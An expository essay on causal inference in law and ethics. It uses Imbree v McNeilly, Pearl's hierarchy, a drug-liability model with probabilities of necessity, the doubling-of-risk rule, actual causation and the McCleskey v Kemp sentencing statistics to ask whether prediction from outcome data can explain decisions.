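# Can learning from the outcomes of past decisions explain moral and legal decisions?

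## What it means to explain a decision, and what outcome data record

Courts, welfare offices, lenders and hospitals keep records of how their cases ended, and a computer program can learn from these records to predict how new cases will end. A program can learn to predict moral judgments in the same way once enough people have rated enough actions as right or wrong. Scholars in law, philosophy and computer science disagree about whether a program that predicts decisions well can also explain them. Some argue that people must supply the explanation, as a model of what causes what or of which considerations ought to count, because past verdicts do not contain it. Others point to evidence that systems trained only to predict can acquire such models during training. They disagree partly because the word "explain" covers several different tasks.

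### Three meanings of "why"

*Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), a road accident case decided by Australia's highest court, the High Court, illustrates the different tasks. Jesse McNeilly was sixteen and had neither a licence nor a learner's permit. Paul Imbree, the father of a friend, let him drive a four-wheel drive along a gravel road in the Northern Territory and sat beside him. McNeilly steered to the right to avoid a piece of tyre. Imbree yelled at him to brake, but McNeilly turned sharply left and accelerated, and the vehicle rolled over, leaving Imbree tetraplegic. The courts held McNeilly liable for damages of about 9.56 million Australian dollars, less 30 per cent for Imbree's own carelessness.

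Someone who asks why McNeilly was liable may want to know what caused the injury. The answer is then a physical fact in the case, that the sharp turn and the acceleration made the vehicle roll.

The same words can also be a question about what caused the judges to rule as they did. The causes include their training, the precedents they had read, counsel's arguments and perhaps their knowledge that an insurance company would pay. Justice Kirby, one of the judges, quoted the legal scholar John Fleming, who called insurance a "hidden persuader" in such cases.

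The question may instead be what justifies the ruling. The judges agreed that McNeilly was liable but gave different reasons. Justices Gummow, Hayne and Kiefel reasoned that the standard of care is objective. A learner owes pedestrians and back-seat passengers the care of a reasonable driver, whatever they know about his inexperience, and the three justices saw no reason why he should owe the person in the front seat less. Justice Kirby accepted much of this but did not think it was enough to overturn the existing law, *Cook v Cook* (1986), which had held learners to a lower standard towards their supervisors. He was willing to overturn it because Australian law had required motor vehicles to carry injury insurance for some 60 years. Justice Heydon saw no need to reconsider *Cook v Cook* on this point, because McNeilly had been careless even by its lower standard.

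In rejecting the insurance argument, Chief Justice Gleeson distinguished causes from justifications. He wrote that insurance might be "a basis for an inclination to be pleased with such an answer" without being a reason for the answer.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to count in its favour. It separates both from explanatory reasons, which explain the action whether or not they favour it or the person thinks they do. A government may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, or because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The case for the tax is equally good whichever motive the government has. A judge's written opinion likewise offers a *rationale*,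 meaning the rule or structure of reasons that justifies the decision. Whether those reasons moved the judge is a psychological question, separate from the legal or moral question of whether they are good reasons.

### What a model fitted to past rulings estimates

*Outcome data* are records of how cases ended (verdicts, ratings, deaths, repayments) and of the cases' features. *Correlational learning* means fitting a model to predict one recorded variable from others, without a built-in account of which variables cause which.

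For rulings, each past case becomes a row in a table, with features x, such as the driver's age and the passenger's role, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the court held the driver liable and 0 if it did not. Suppose that n past cases share the same features and that the court held the driver liable in k of them. A common fitting method chooses the number p that minimizes the total squared error, k(1 − p)² + (n − k)p², which gives p = k/n. If the driver lost 30 of 40 cases, the model's output for the next such case is 0.75. This output is an estimate of P(y|x), the probability of the ruling given the recorded features. Real tables have far too many combinations of features for this counting to work, so real models also use data from similar cases, but they still estimate the same quantity.

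The estimates can be very accurate. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions, to thousands of rulings by 21 magistrates. Trees at most five questions deep, using features such as prior revocations, pending cases and the defendant's age, matched 75 to 100 per cent of each magistrate's rulings, and at least 85 per cent for 17 of the 21.

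Such a tree does not necessarily show the magistrate's own reasoning. The researchers worked with a set of good models for each magistrate, and a tree based on pending cases may predict rulings as well as one based on something that usually accompanies them. They called a ruling "unexplainable" if every model in the set got it wrong, so "explain" here means "predict". No model of the records can detect a magistrate's reaction to something that nobody wrote down, and the researchers concluded that many inconsistencies come from gaps in information and record-keeping, not from arbitrary judging.

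*Imbree v McNeilly* would be a single row in a table like this, recording that the driver was sixteen and unlicensed, the supervising passenger was hurt, and the driver was liable. The row would be the same whichever of the judges' rationales was right. Results can also vary while the rule stays fixed. Four lower-court judges applied *Cook v Cook* to the same crash and reached four different results. The trial judge found McNeilly negligent and put Imbree's share of the blame at 30 per cent. On appeal, one judge put it at half, another put it at two-thirds, and the third found that McNeilly was not negligent. Courts publish their reasons, and a model can take that text as input, but a table of outcomes omits it.

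The same data can fit several models that disagree on other questions, a general difficulty called *underdetermination*. One rule might hold learners liable because every driver owes the same care, and another because they carry insurance. Where every vehicle on the road is insured, both rules fit the road cases equally well, but they give different answers for a learner steering an uninsured boat. Chief Justice Gleeson made much the same objection, that an answer based on compulsory insurance might change where there was none, and Justice Kirby expressly left vehicles on water and in the air undecided. Ten thousand more road cases would not help to choose between the rules, because every vehicle in them would be insured.

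Even a binding rule can have little visible effect on court rulings. *Cook v Cook* stood for more than 20 years, yet the High Court of Australia found few if any decided cases in which a court had used it to deny liability. The judges assumed that it had influenced settlements, which a table of court rulings would not include.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorted questions about causes into three levels. The first level, seeing, concerns P(y|x), the probability of y given that we observe x. The second, doing, concerns P(y|do(x)), the probability of y if we intervene to set X to x. The third, imagining, concerns P(yₓ|x′,y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

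| Level | A legal question | A moral question |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How often do courts hold the driver liable when a learner was at the wheel? | How often do people call an act wrong when it broke a promise? |
| Doing | How many learners would crash if parliament required dual controls in their cars? | Would people judge a broken promise less harshly if we told them that a threat had extracted it? |
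| Imagining | McNeilly swerved and the car rolled. Would it have rolled had he driven over the tyre? | Ann broke her promise of a lift and her friend missed his operation. Would he have missed it had she kept her word? |

Correlational learning answers questions in the first row. Pearl illustrates the step to the second row with a shop owner who wants to know what will happen if they double a price. The owner cannot learn this from past sales at high prices, because whatever raised the price then may also have changed what customers wanted.

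Stating the difference exactly requires a *structural causal model*, which is a list of variables with an equation for each that shows how other variables and chance factors outside the model produce its value. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. Someone rolls two dice, U₁ and U₂, and reports only their sum, X = U₁ + U₂, and their difference, Y = U₁ − U₂. Anyone who sees a sum of two can be certain that the difference is zero, since both dice must show one. In symbols, P(Y=0|X=2) = 1.

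An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. In the model, it replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. If the person with the dice announces "two" regardless of the roll, the dice do not change. The difference is still zero in six of the 36 possible rolls, so P(Y=0|do(X=2)) = 1/6. We can infer with certainty from an observed sum of two that the difference is zero, but setting the sum to two does not affect the difference.

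A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. You call heads and lose. An intervention that changes your call to tails has no effect on your average winnings, because the coin is equally likely to land either way. But you called heads and lost, so the coin landed tails, and calling tails would have won you $10,000. To calculate a counterfactual, we use the actual result to work out the hidden circumstances, such as how the coin landed, then change one thing, such as your call, and recalculate the outcome.

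Courts often ask this kind of question. An act is a *but-for cause* of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. As Pearl describes the test, this must be more likely than not in a civil case. Such claims are hard to support with evidence because nobody observes the same person both with and without the act. Wang and colleagues note that even a randomised experiment cannot show how the two outcomes are related in one individual. Counterfactual claims therefore rest on stronger assumptions, which often cannot be tested.

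*Identification* means showing that data plus stated assumptions fix the answer to a causal question. Suppose a road agency wants to know how often learners would crash if every one of them had a supervisor. It has records of supervised learners, but age affects both who gets a supervisor and who crashes. If age is the only thing that affects both, a standard formula gives the answer:

P(crash|do(supervised)) = Σ P(crash|supervised, age) × P(age), summed over the age groups.

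In an invented example, half of all learners are under 18, and supervised learners crash at a rate of 10 per cent if under 18 and 2 per cent if older. The formula gives a crash rate of 6 per cent. If nine in ten of the supervised learners on record are under 18, the raw crash rate among them is 9.2 per cent, and an agency that relied on it would overstate the danger by about half. The correction depends entirely on the assumption about age, and Pearl says explicitly that in a set-up like this one the data cannot be used to test it. Someone has to know it already or find it out in another way. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such outside knowledge is normally needed, though they also stress that fairly mild assumptions can let an analyst learn a lot.

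Causal structure also matters for prediction when circumstances change. When the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on, the difference is called *distribution shift* and the new cases are *out-of-distribution*. A model trained on learner-driver claims from the years of *Cook v Cook* would be subject to such a shift from 28 August 2008, when the High Court abandoned that case's rule. Pearl argues that we cannot tell from associations alone which mechanisms a change has affected, and so cannot tell which parts of the old model to keep.

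### What ought to count

A *normative model* is an explicit account of which considerations count for or against a decision and how they combine. Even a complete causal model of judges would explain what influenced their rulings without justifying them. For example, a causal model of the judges in *Imbree v McNeilly* would show how much insurance influenced them, but Justice Kirby and Chief Justice Gleeson could have agreed on that amount and still disagreed about whether insurance should carry any weight.

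The causal history of the crash also does not settle how to divide the loss. If Imbree had kept driving, the boy could not have rolled the car, so Imbree's choice to let him drive also passes the but-for test. The judges arrived at 30 per cent by comparing how far each person had fallen short of the care required of him, and that comparison needs a standard of care.

Common-law courts treat precedent as a reason for deciding the same way again, so past rulings have normative force. But how much force they have is a normative question. Although the High Court of Australia acknowledged the value of predictable decisions and the age of *Cook v Cook*, it overruled the case because it considered it a departure from principle. Counting the rulings that had followed *Cook v Cook* could not have shown whether the court was right to overrule it.

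Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the United States Supreme Court, argued in 1897 that the law is nothing more than a prophecy of what courts will do. If he was right, a model that predicted every ruling would fully explain the law, at least for a client who wants to know what will happen to him. But a judge can hardly decide a case by predicting her own ruling.

Legal and moral models can also give different answers on the same facts. In *Nettleship v Weston*, an English case of 1971, a man gave a friend's wife driving lessons after checking that her insurance covered him, and was hurt when she hit a lamp-post. The court held her liable to him. Lord Denning, one of the judges, wrote that "Morally the learner driver is not at fault" and that the law made her liable because she was insured. A table of court rulings would record her as liable, but a table of moral ratings might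 well record her as blameless. A program trained on either table would reproduce its answers, and the person who built the program would choose which table to use.

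## Did the drug kill the patient? Proving that an act caused a harm

A court usually has to find that a defendant's act caused the harm before it asks what ought to count against the defendant. Suppose a patient took a drug and died, and his family sues the manufacturer. Bareinboim and colleagues built a small model of such a drug, with invented patients and a full set of equations. The model shows how much one can prove about a death from hospital records and what an expert witness has to add, although they did not present it as a lawsuit.

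### Records that favour the drug

In the model, 2,900 of every 10,000 patients take the drug, and 2,150 of them (74 per cent) survive. Of the 7,100 who do not take it, 2,270 (32 per cent) survive. A program fitted to these records would correctly predict that treated patients are more likely to survive than untreated ones, and the manufacturer would no doubt present the same comparison to the jury.

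The equations reveal why the treated patients do better. A quarter of all patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Nobody records resistance, but 95 per cent of resistant patients have hypertension, which the hospital does record, and no other patients have it. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90 per cent of patients with hypertension and to 10 per cent of those without. Its effect depends on resistance:

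| Patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant (25 per cent) | 100 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Not resistant (75 per cent) | 0 per cent | 30 per cent |

The drug saves the resistant patients who would have died without it, and kills the other patients who would have lived without it. Because doctors prescribe it mainly for hypertension, 2,150 of the 2,900 treated patients are resistant, compared with 350 of the 7,100 untreated ones. The treated group therefore contains most of the people the drug helps.

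If a health official gave the drug to everyone, only the resistant quarter would survive, so P(survival|do(drug)) = 0.25. If the official withdrew it, survival would be 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40. The drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points on average, although survival in the records is 42 points higher among those who took it.

### What a causal diagram adds

No court would have the equations, but an expert might know something about how the doctors prescribed and could record this in a *causal diagram*. The diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, but doesn't show how large the effects are. Here, the arrows run from resistance to both hypertension and survival, from hypertension to the drug, and from the drug to survival.

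The diagram links the drug to survival along two routes. One is the drug's own effect. The other is a *back-door path*, which leads backwards from the drug to hypertension and resistance and then forwards to survival. Comparing patients who are alike in hypertension closes the back-door path, because among them resistance has no further influence on who gets the drug. The hospital can make that comparison from its records:

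| Patients | Share of all patients | Survival, treated | Survival, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hypertension | 23.75 per cent | 100 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Without hypertension | 76.25 per cent | 1.64 per cent | 30.66 per cent |

*Back-door adjustment* is the formula from the learner-driver example, with hypertension in place of age:

P(survival|do(drug)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

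P(survival|do(no drug)) = 0.2375 × 0.70 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.40

The expert has reached the correct answers without a trial, the equations or any measurement of resistance. But the calculation assumes that the diagram is right to leave out other arrows, so that nothing else affects both the prescription and survival. If the doctors had also withheld the drug from patients who looked frail, the adjusted figures would be wrong.

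Nobody could detect such a mistake from the records. Bareinboim and colleagues wrote a second set of equations that produces the same frequencies in the hospital's records, although the drug has no effect on anyone. In that version, the unrecorded influences on the doctor's choice also affect who survives, and 44.2 per cent of patients would survive whether the drug were given to everyone or to no one. The family's expert would therefore need other evidence for the diagram, such as the doctors' testimony about how they chose.

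### The causal hierarchy theorem

This difficulty is general. Pearl distinguishes three levels of questions, about seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the *causal hierarchy theorem*: for almost every structural causal model, knowing all the answers on one level does not settle all the questions on the level above.

Whatever the true model is, another model produces the same observations but gives a different answer about some intervention, so the theorem has no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing. The step from doing to imagining does have exceptions, for instance where some relationships are deterministic, which is why the theorem includes the word "almost". Here "almost" means that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible models, just as a line takes up no area on a page. A model picked at random from a smooth probability distribution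 would have zero chance of being an exception.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related result using a different measure of rarity. The result implies that no statistical test could verify that we are dealing with one of the exceptions. So statistics cannot confirm any assumption that would generally let us calculate counterfactuals from experiments.

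The theorem applies only to what follows from data alone, whereas the back-door calculation also used a diagram. Bareinboim and colleagues show that when a diagram includes every common cause and the hospital has recorded them all, the records determine the effect of any intervention. The theorem also shows only that some questions on the higher level stay open, so a particular question may still have an answer.

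The assumption that nature's mechanisms are drawn at random from a smooth distribution may also be wrong. Most things have no effect on most other things, and a distribution that allows for this gives special cases a non-negligible probability. Researchers who assume this kind of simple structure can often recover parts of a causal diagram from observations. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks trained only to predict also learn such diagrams.

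Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned what causes an outcome. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes in 26 per cent of cases. More unedited pictures would not have exposed the problem, because hue and shape always agreed in them. An average of 13.6 edits per picture was enough to establish what a network was responding to, if the right description was among the researchers' candidates.

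### Would this patient have lived?

The family's claim belongs to the third level. Their relative took the drug and died, and they have to show that he would have lived without it. The *probability of necessity*, or PN, is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the act, given that both did occur:

PN = P(would have lived without the drug | took it and died)

PN is easy to calculate from the full model. Bareinboim and colleagues list all 16 combinations of background circumstances with their probabilities. In four of them, with a total probability of 0.075 (750 patients in 10,000), the patient takes the drug and dies. None of these patients is resistant. In two of the four, with a total probability of 0.0225, the patient would have survived without the drug. PN is therefore 0.0225/0.075 = 0.30. The civil standard, more likely than not, requires a probability above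 0.5, so the family loses even though the drug does more harm than good on average.

Without the equations the question is much harder, and even a perfect randomised trial may not help. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half of all patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it, both in the records and in a trial. The treatment may do nothing, or it may cure every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have recovered. The trial results are the same in both cases, but for a treated patient who died, PN is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

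Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far data can narrow the answer when nobody knows the mechanism. Records combined with a trial give these limits:

[P(death) − P(death|do(no drug))] / P(drug, death) ≤ PN

PN ≤ [P(survival|do(no drug)) − P(no drug, survival)] / P(drug, death)

A lower limit below 0 or an upper limit above 1 adds no information, since every probability lies between 0 and 1. For the family's claim, the limits are (0.558 − 0.600)/0.075 = −0.56 and (0.400 − 0.227)/0.075 = 2.31, so PN could be anything from 0 to 1.

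Counting patients shows why. A trial would establish that 6,000 of the 10,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. The records show that 4,830 untreated patients died, so the other 1,170 who would die without the drug must be among the 2,900 who took it. They could include all 750 treated patients who died, in which case the drug killed none of the 750. They could also all be among the 2,150 treated patients who survived, in which case the drug killed all 750.

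The diagram and the record of hypertension narrow the range dramatically. Every treated patient with hypertension survived, so the family's relative did not have it, and the expert can look only at patients like him. Without the drug, 30.66 per cent of them live. With it, 1.64 per cent live. Some of those who would live without the drug might also live with it, but they cannot make up more than 1.64 per cent of the group. The share of the group that would live without the drug and die with it therefore lies between 29.02 and 30.66 per cent. Since 98.36 per cent of the group die when treated,

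0.2902/0.9836 = 0.295 ≤ PN ≤ 0.3066/0.9836 = 0.312

The true value of 0.30 lies inside this range, and the family loses at every value in the range. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower limits of this kind for cases where studies have measured more patient characteristics, though how much narrower depends on the case. Here the range is small because almost no one without hypertension survives taking the drug.

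Combining records with a trial can also prove a claim that looked very weak. Tian and Pearl imagined a lawsuit over the death of a Mr A. In the trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 died without it, so the manufacturer could call the added risk minor. In the records, where patients chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The trial's death rate without the drug implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 non-users who died make up that whole number, so none of the users would have died without the drug. The drug therefore killed both users who died, and PN is 1.

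That conclusion is fragile. If 15 untreated patients in 1,000 had died in the trial instead of 14, two of the users would have died without the drug. Those could be the two who did die or two others, so PN could again be anything from 0 to 1. Tian and Pearl invented the numbers to illustrate their point and set aside sampling error. A real trial of this size could not reliably distinguish 14 deaths per 1,000 from 15.

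Even if the records give an exact probability, they cannot show which way of compensating families is fairer. If the families of all 750 treated patients who died sued on the same evidence, a court that required a probability above 0.5 would reject every claim, although the drug killed 225 of the patients. Had PN been 0.6, the manufacturer would have had to pay all 750 families, including 300 whose relatives would have died anyway. A scheme could instead pay each family in proportion to the probability. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) mentions compensation for cancers after radiation exposure as one use of PN.

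### The doubling-of-risk rule

In lawsuits over toxic substances, courts have often relied on a simpler calculation. The *relative risk*, RR, is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 unexposed people fall ill and 25 in 1,000 exposed people do. RR is 2.5, and 15 of the 25 exposed cases are more than we would expect without the exposure. The rule takes the probability that the exposure caused any one of those cases to be 15/25, or 60 per cent. In general the probability is

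(RR − 1)/RR

which is above one half whenever RR is above 2.

A federal court in California stated the rule in *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after being vaccinated against swine flu. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes the court's reasoning that a relative risk above two meant a better than even chance that the vaccine was responsible. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* reports that in 2004 another federal court in California required a doubling of the risk before a woman could prove that her silicone implants had caused her breast cancer. Other judges have resisted the rule. In 1999, for example, an appeals court rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

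Tian and Pearl identified two assumptions behind the formula. The first is that the exposed and unexposed people are comparable, so that the difference in their rates comes from the exposure. The second is that the exposure never prevents the disease. If only the first assumption holds, the formula gives the lowest value PN could have. A relative risk above 2 is then enough to prove causation, but a lower one does not disprove it. The treatment that cured half of its patients and killed the other half had a relative risk of 1, so the formula gives 0 although PN was 1. A court that insists on a doubled risk can therefore reject claims that are more likely true than false.

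The choice of comparison group also matters. In the drug model, the raw records give a relative risk of death of 0.38, which suggests the drug protects people. A trial on all patients would give a relative risk of 1.25, from which the formula gives a probability of causation of 0.20. Among patients without hypertension, the relative risk is 1.42 and the formula gives 0.295, close to the true probability of 0.30. None of these relative risks reaches 2, but they would give a jury very different impressions of the drug.

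A relative risk measured in one town may also mislead in another. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a disease as the result of several component causes that together are sufficient to produce it. The measured strength of one component depends on how common the others are. For example, a chemical might always cause a cancer in carriers of a certain gene and never in anyone else, while 1 per cent of people get the cancer without the chemical. In a town where 0.5 per cent of people carry the gene, exposure would raise the rate to about 1.5 per cent, a relative risk of 1.5. In a town where 2 per cent carry it, exposure would raise the rate to about 3 per cent, a relative risk of 3. A claimant in the second town would win and one in the first would lose, although the chemical works in the same way in both.

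The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised the more basic objection that the formula counts the extra cases that occur during a study but misses cases that would have occurred anyway and that the exposure brought forward. Suppose that over ten years 30 in 100 exposed people fall ill and 20 in 100 unexposed people do. The relative risk is 1.5, and the formula gives one third. If the exposure caused ten extra cases and did not affect the other 20, one third is right. But if it also made those 20 people ill five years early, it contributed to all 30 cases, even though the ten-year totals would be the same.

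Everyone dies eventually, so in a study that lasted long enough, any poison would have a relative risk of death of 1. When a court asks whether the patient would have died without the drug, it must therefore mean whether he would have died when he did. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, counted the unqualified use of the formula among the most common errors of expert witnesses, and found it so widespread that it had become part of legal precedent.

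Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, replies that such objections may be true in principle, but the person bringing the claim still has to prove it. If there is serious evidence that an exposure acts at particular times or on particular people, researchers can study that subgroup, and the relative risk within it is again the natural measure. The blog also lists scientists who have endorsed the doubling rule.

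The reply works well when an exposure affects only some people, as the division by hypertension showed. It is weaker against the objection about time, because if an exposure brings the disease on earlier for everyone, counting extra cases will not reveal this in any subgroup. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it does not turn a lower limit on the probability into the probability itself.

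### Two fires

The but-for test sometimes fails even when everyone knows what happened. Suppose two people each light a fire, the fires merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have done so. The house would still have burned without the first fire, or without the second, so neither fire is a but-for cause. Under the test, neither person caused the damage, and the owner gets nothing.

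The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed a test that avoids this result. An act is a cause of a harm if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS) of conditions that actually held. The first fire, the dry timber and the wind were together enough to burn the house, but the timber and wind would not have been enough without the fire. The first fire is therefore a cause, and so is the second for the same reason. This idea is close to the epidemiologists' sets of component causes.

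If instead the first fire destroys the house at noon and the second arrives an hour later, the first still fails the but-for test, since the second would have burned the house at one o'clock. The NESS test correctly excludes the second fire as a cause if that fire's sufficient set has to include a standing house, because there was none at one o'clock. But to know that the set must include a standing house, we must already know how fire destroys houses. Critics have objected that judging whether a set is "sufficient" requires much of the causal knowledge that the test was supposed to supply.

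A structural causal model makes that knowledge explicit. Tian and Pearl acknowledged that PN is too crude when a cause works through several stages, and pointed to a definition of actual causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The definition's central idea is to change the act while holding some of the other variables fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, those variables must keep their actual values.

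For the fires at noon and one o'clock, the model must include a variable for whether each fire reached a standing house. The second fire did not. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the first fire, the house survives, so the first fire was a cause. If we remove the second fire instead, the house burns whatever we hold fixed, so the second fire was not a cause.

When the fires merge, the 2015 version counts the two together as the cause and each of them as part of it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions allowed a variable to take a value it did not actually have, so we can suppose that nobody lit the second fire. The damage then depends on the first fire, so each fire counts as a cause in its own right. Under either approach, the owner still has a claim.

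A table of outcomes would list two fires and one burned house whether the fires merged or arrived an hour apart. A program could learn from such a table that houses burn when people light fires near them. To decide who burned this particular house, someone has to add variables for when each fire reached it.

### Omissions and what counts as normal

Harm that results from a failure to act raises a further problem. In the drug model, a patient with hypertension might not get the drug because his doctor forgot to prescribe it, and then die. Every treated patient with hypertension survives, so the records and the diagram together imply that the drug would have saved him. The doctor's failure to prescribe it is therefore a but-for cause of his death.

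But the patient also had a neighbour with the same tablets at home. If she had brought him some, he would have lived, so her failure to do so passes the but-for test too. The NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definition do not distinguish her from the doctor either, because the two have the same role in the relevant equation, which is that the patient gets the drug if either of them provides it. Yet most people would say that the doctor's failure, but not the neighbour's, caused the death.

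Since the equations are the same in both cases, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock added a ranking of situations by how normal they are. On their account, a change to what happened shows that something was a cause only if the changed situation is at least as normal as the actual one. The doctor's failure therefore counts as a cause, because it is more normal for a doctor to prescribe the right drug than to forget it. The neighbour's failure does not, because it is less normal for a neighbour to hand out prescription tablets than to keep them in the cabinet.

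"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In the drug model, doctors treat 90 per cent of patients with hypertension, so forgetting to treat one is unusual, and it is also wrong. In a clinic where doctors forgot nine times out of ten, forgetting would be usual but still wrong. Hospital records can show how often doctors forget, but a court that wants to hold the clinic's doctors responsible has to base their duty to treat on medical standards or the law.

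Many lawyers would object to making causation depend on norms. Wright, for example, treats causation as purely factual. On this view, the neighbour's inaction caused the death as much as the doctor's did, but the neighbour is not liable because she had no duty to help. An advantage of this view is that people can disagree about duties and still agree about what caused the death.

The court still needs norms to decide what question to put to the causal model. To apply the but-for test, it must say what the defendant would have done instead. Suppose a driver doing 70 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone hits a child who runs into the road, and he could not have stopped in time at 50 either. His speeding made no difference if the alternative is driving at 50, but he caused the accident if the alternative is leaving the car at home. The physics is the same in both comparisons. A court deciding whether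 his negligence caused the injury chooses the first, because the law allowed him to drive but not to speed. In a discrimination claim, the court must imagine the same case with a person of another race and decide what else about that person would stay the same.

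## Did race decide the sentence? Statistics in McCleskey v. Kemp

In October 1978 a jury in Fulton County, Georgia, convicted Warren McCleskey, a black man, of murdering a white police officer during the robbery of a furniture store. The jury recommended a death sentence, which Georgia law then required the judge to impose. McCleskey later asked the federal courts to overturn the sentence because of racial discrimination. His main evidence was a statistical study of how Georgia had sentenced other people. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four, in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987).

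### The Baldus study

Three professors, David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth, had collected data on more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. They grouped the cases by the race of the defendant and of the victim:

| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Court imposed death |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70 per cent | 22 per cent |
| White defendant, white victim | 32 per cent | 8 per cent |
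| White defendant, black victim | 19 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15 per cent | 1 per cent |

Overall, 11 per cent of defendants charged with killing white people received a death sentence, against 1 per cent of those charged with killing black people. When cases are grouped only by the defendant's race, white defendants received death sentences more often than black defendants (7 per cent against 4 per cent). The percentages imply that only about one black defendant in seven was charged with killing a white person, so the low rate in cases with black victims pulled down the average for black defendants.

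Killings of white people may have differed in other ways. More of them might have happened during robberies, for example, which Georgia law treats as an aggravating circumstance. Baldus therefore took account of 230 variables other than race that could have explained the gap. In a model with 39 of them, killing a white person multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3. The Court described this as "4.3 times as likely", but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 4.3 raises a 1 per cent chance of a death sentence to about 4 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance to 81 per cent. In the same model, black defendants' odds of a death sentence were only 1.1 times those of other defendants.

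Baldus also sorted the cases into eight levels of seriousness. He testified that race made no difference in the most serious cases, where everyone would agree on the sentence, and mattered most in the middle range, where prosecutors and jurors had a real choice. In that range, where he placed McCleskey's case, 34.4 per cent of white-victim cases and 14.4 per cent of black-victim cases ended in a death sentence.

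### The majority and the dissent

The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid, but it did not assume that race had influenced any sentence. One of the two parts of the Constitution McCleskey relied on was the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, held that McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and that he had offered no evidence specific to his case.

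Courts had accepted statistics as proof of discrimination by employers and by officials who select jurors. Powell considered those cases different because a single employer makes many decisions on a limited set of criteria and can be asked to explain the pattern. The Georgia figures came from hundreds of separate juries, each of which could consider anything relevant about the crime and the defendant.

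McCleskey also relied on the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments. Powell answered that the study showed at most "a discrepancy that appears to correlate with race". He accepted that there was some risk of prejudice, but thought it came with the discretion that also lets juries show mercy. Powell feared that if McCleskey won, defendants could challenge any kind of penalty over any unexplained disparity. He thought legislatures should deal with such arguments.

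Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that a prisoner need not prove his own sentence was arbitrary, because the Eighth Amendment concerns the risk of an arbitrary sentence. He also thought the study revealed a good deal about McCleskey. In a passage that the Texas Observer (1988) printed, he compared the rates of 34 and 14 per cent and concluded that, among defendants like McCleskey who were sentenced to death, almost six in ten would have escaped that sentence if their victims had been black.

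### From a correlation to an effect

Brennan's conclusion depends on two inferences. The first is that the correlation in the records reflects an effect of the victim's race on sentences, and the second is that this effect is evidence about McCleskey's own sentence.

To show that race had an effect, Baldus had to compare cases that were alike in everything else that might have produced the gap. The trial judge doubted that he had done so. The questionnaires did not fully capture how serious each murder was, and some lacked information about plea offers or the credibility of witnesses. Race also became much less statistically significant when the researchers added 20 more variables. A more powerful program would not solve this problem. Copus, Hübert and Laqueur warn in *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Credibility Revolution in Empirical Legal Studies* that machine learning does not correct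 bias from variables missing from the data.

But an omitted variable can plausibly explain only so much. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out the limit in 1959, in a debate about smoking and lung cancer. In Baldus's middle range, the death-sentence rate was 2.4 times as high in cases with white victims as in cases with black victims. If race had no effect, a single unrecorded factor could explain the whole gap only if it was at least 2.4 times as common in the white-victim cases, even after Baldus had grouped the cases by seriousness. Such a factor may exist, but the objection would be more convincing if someone could identify it.

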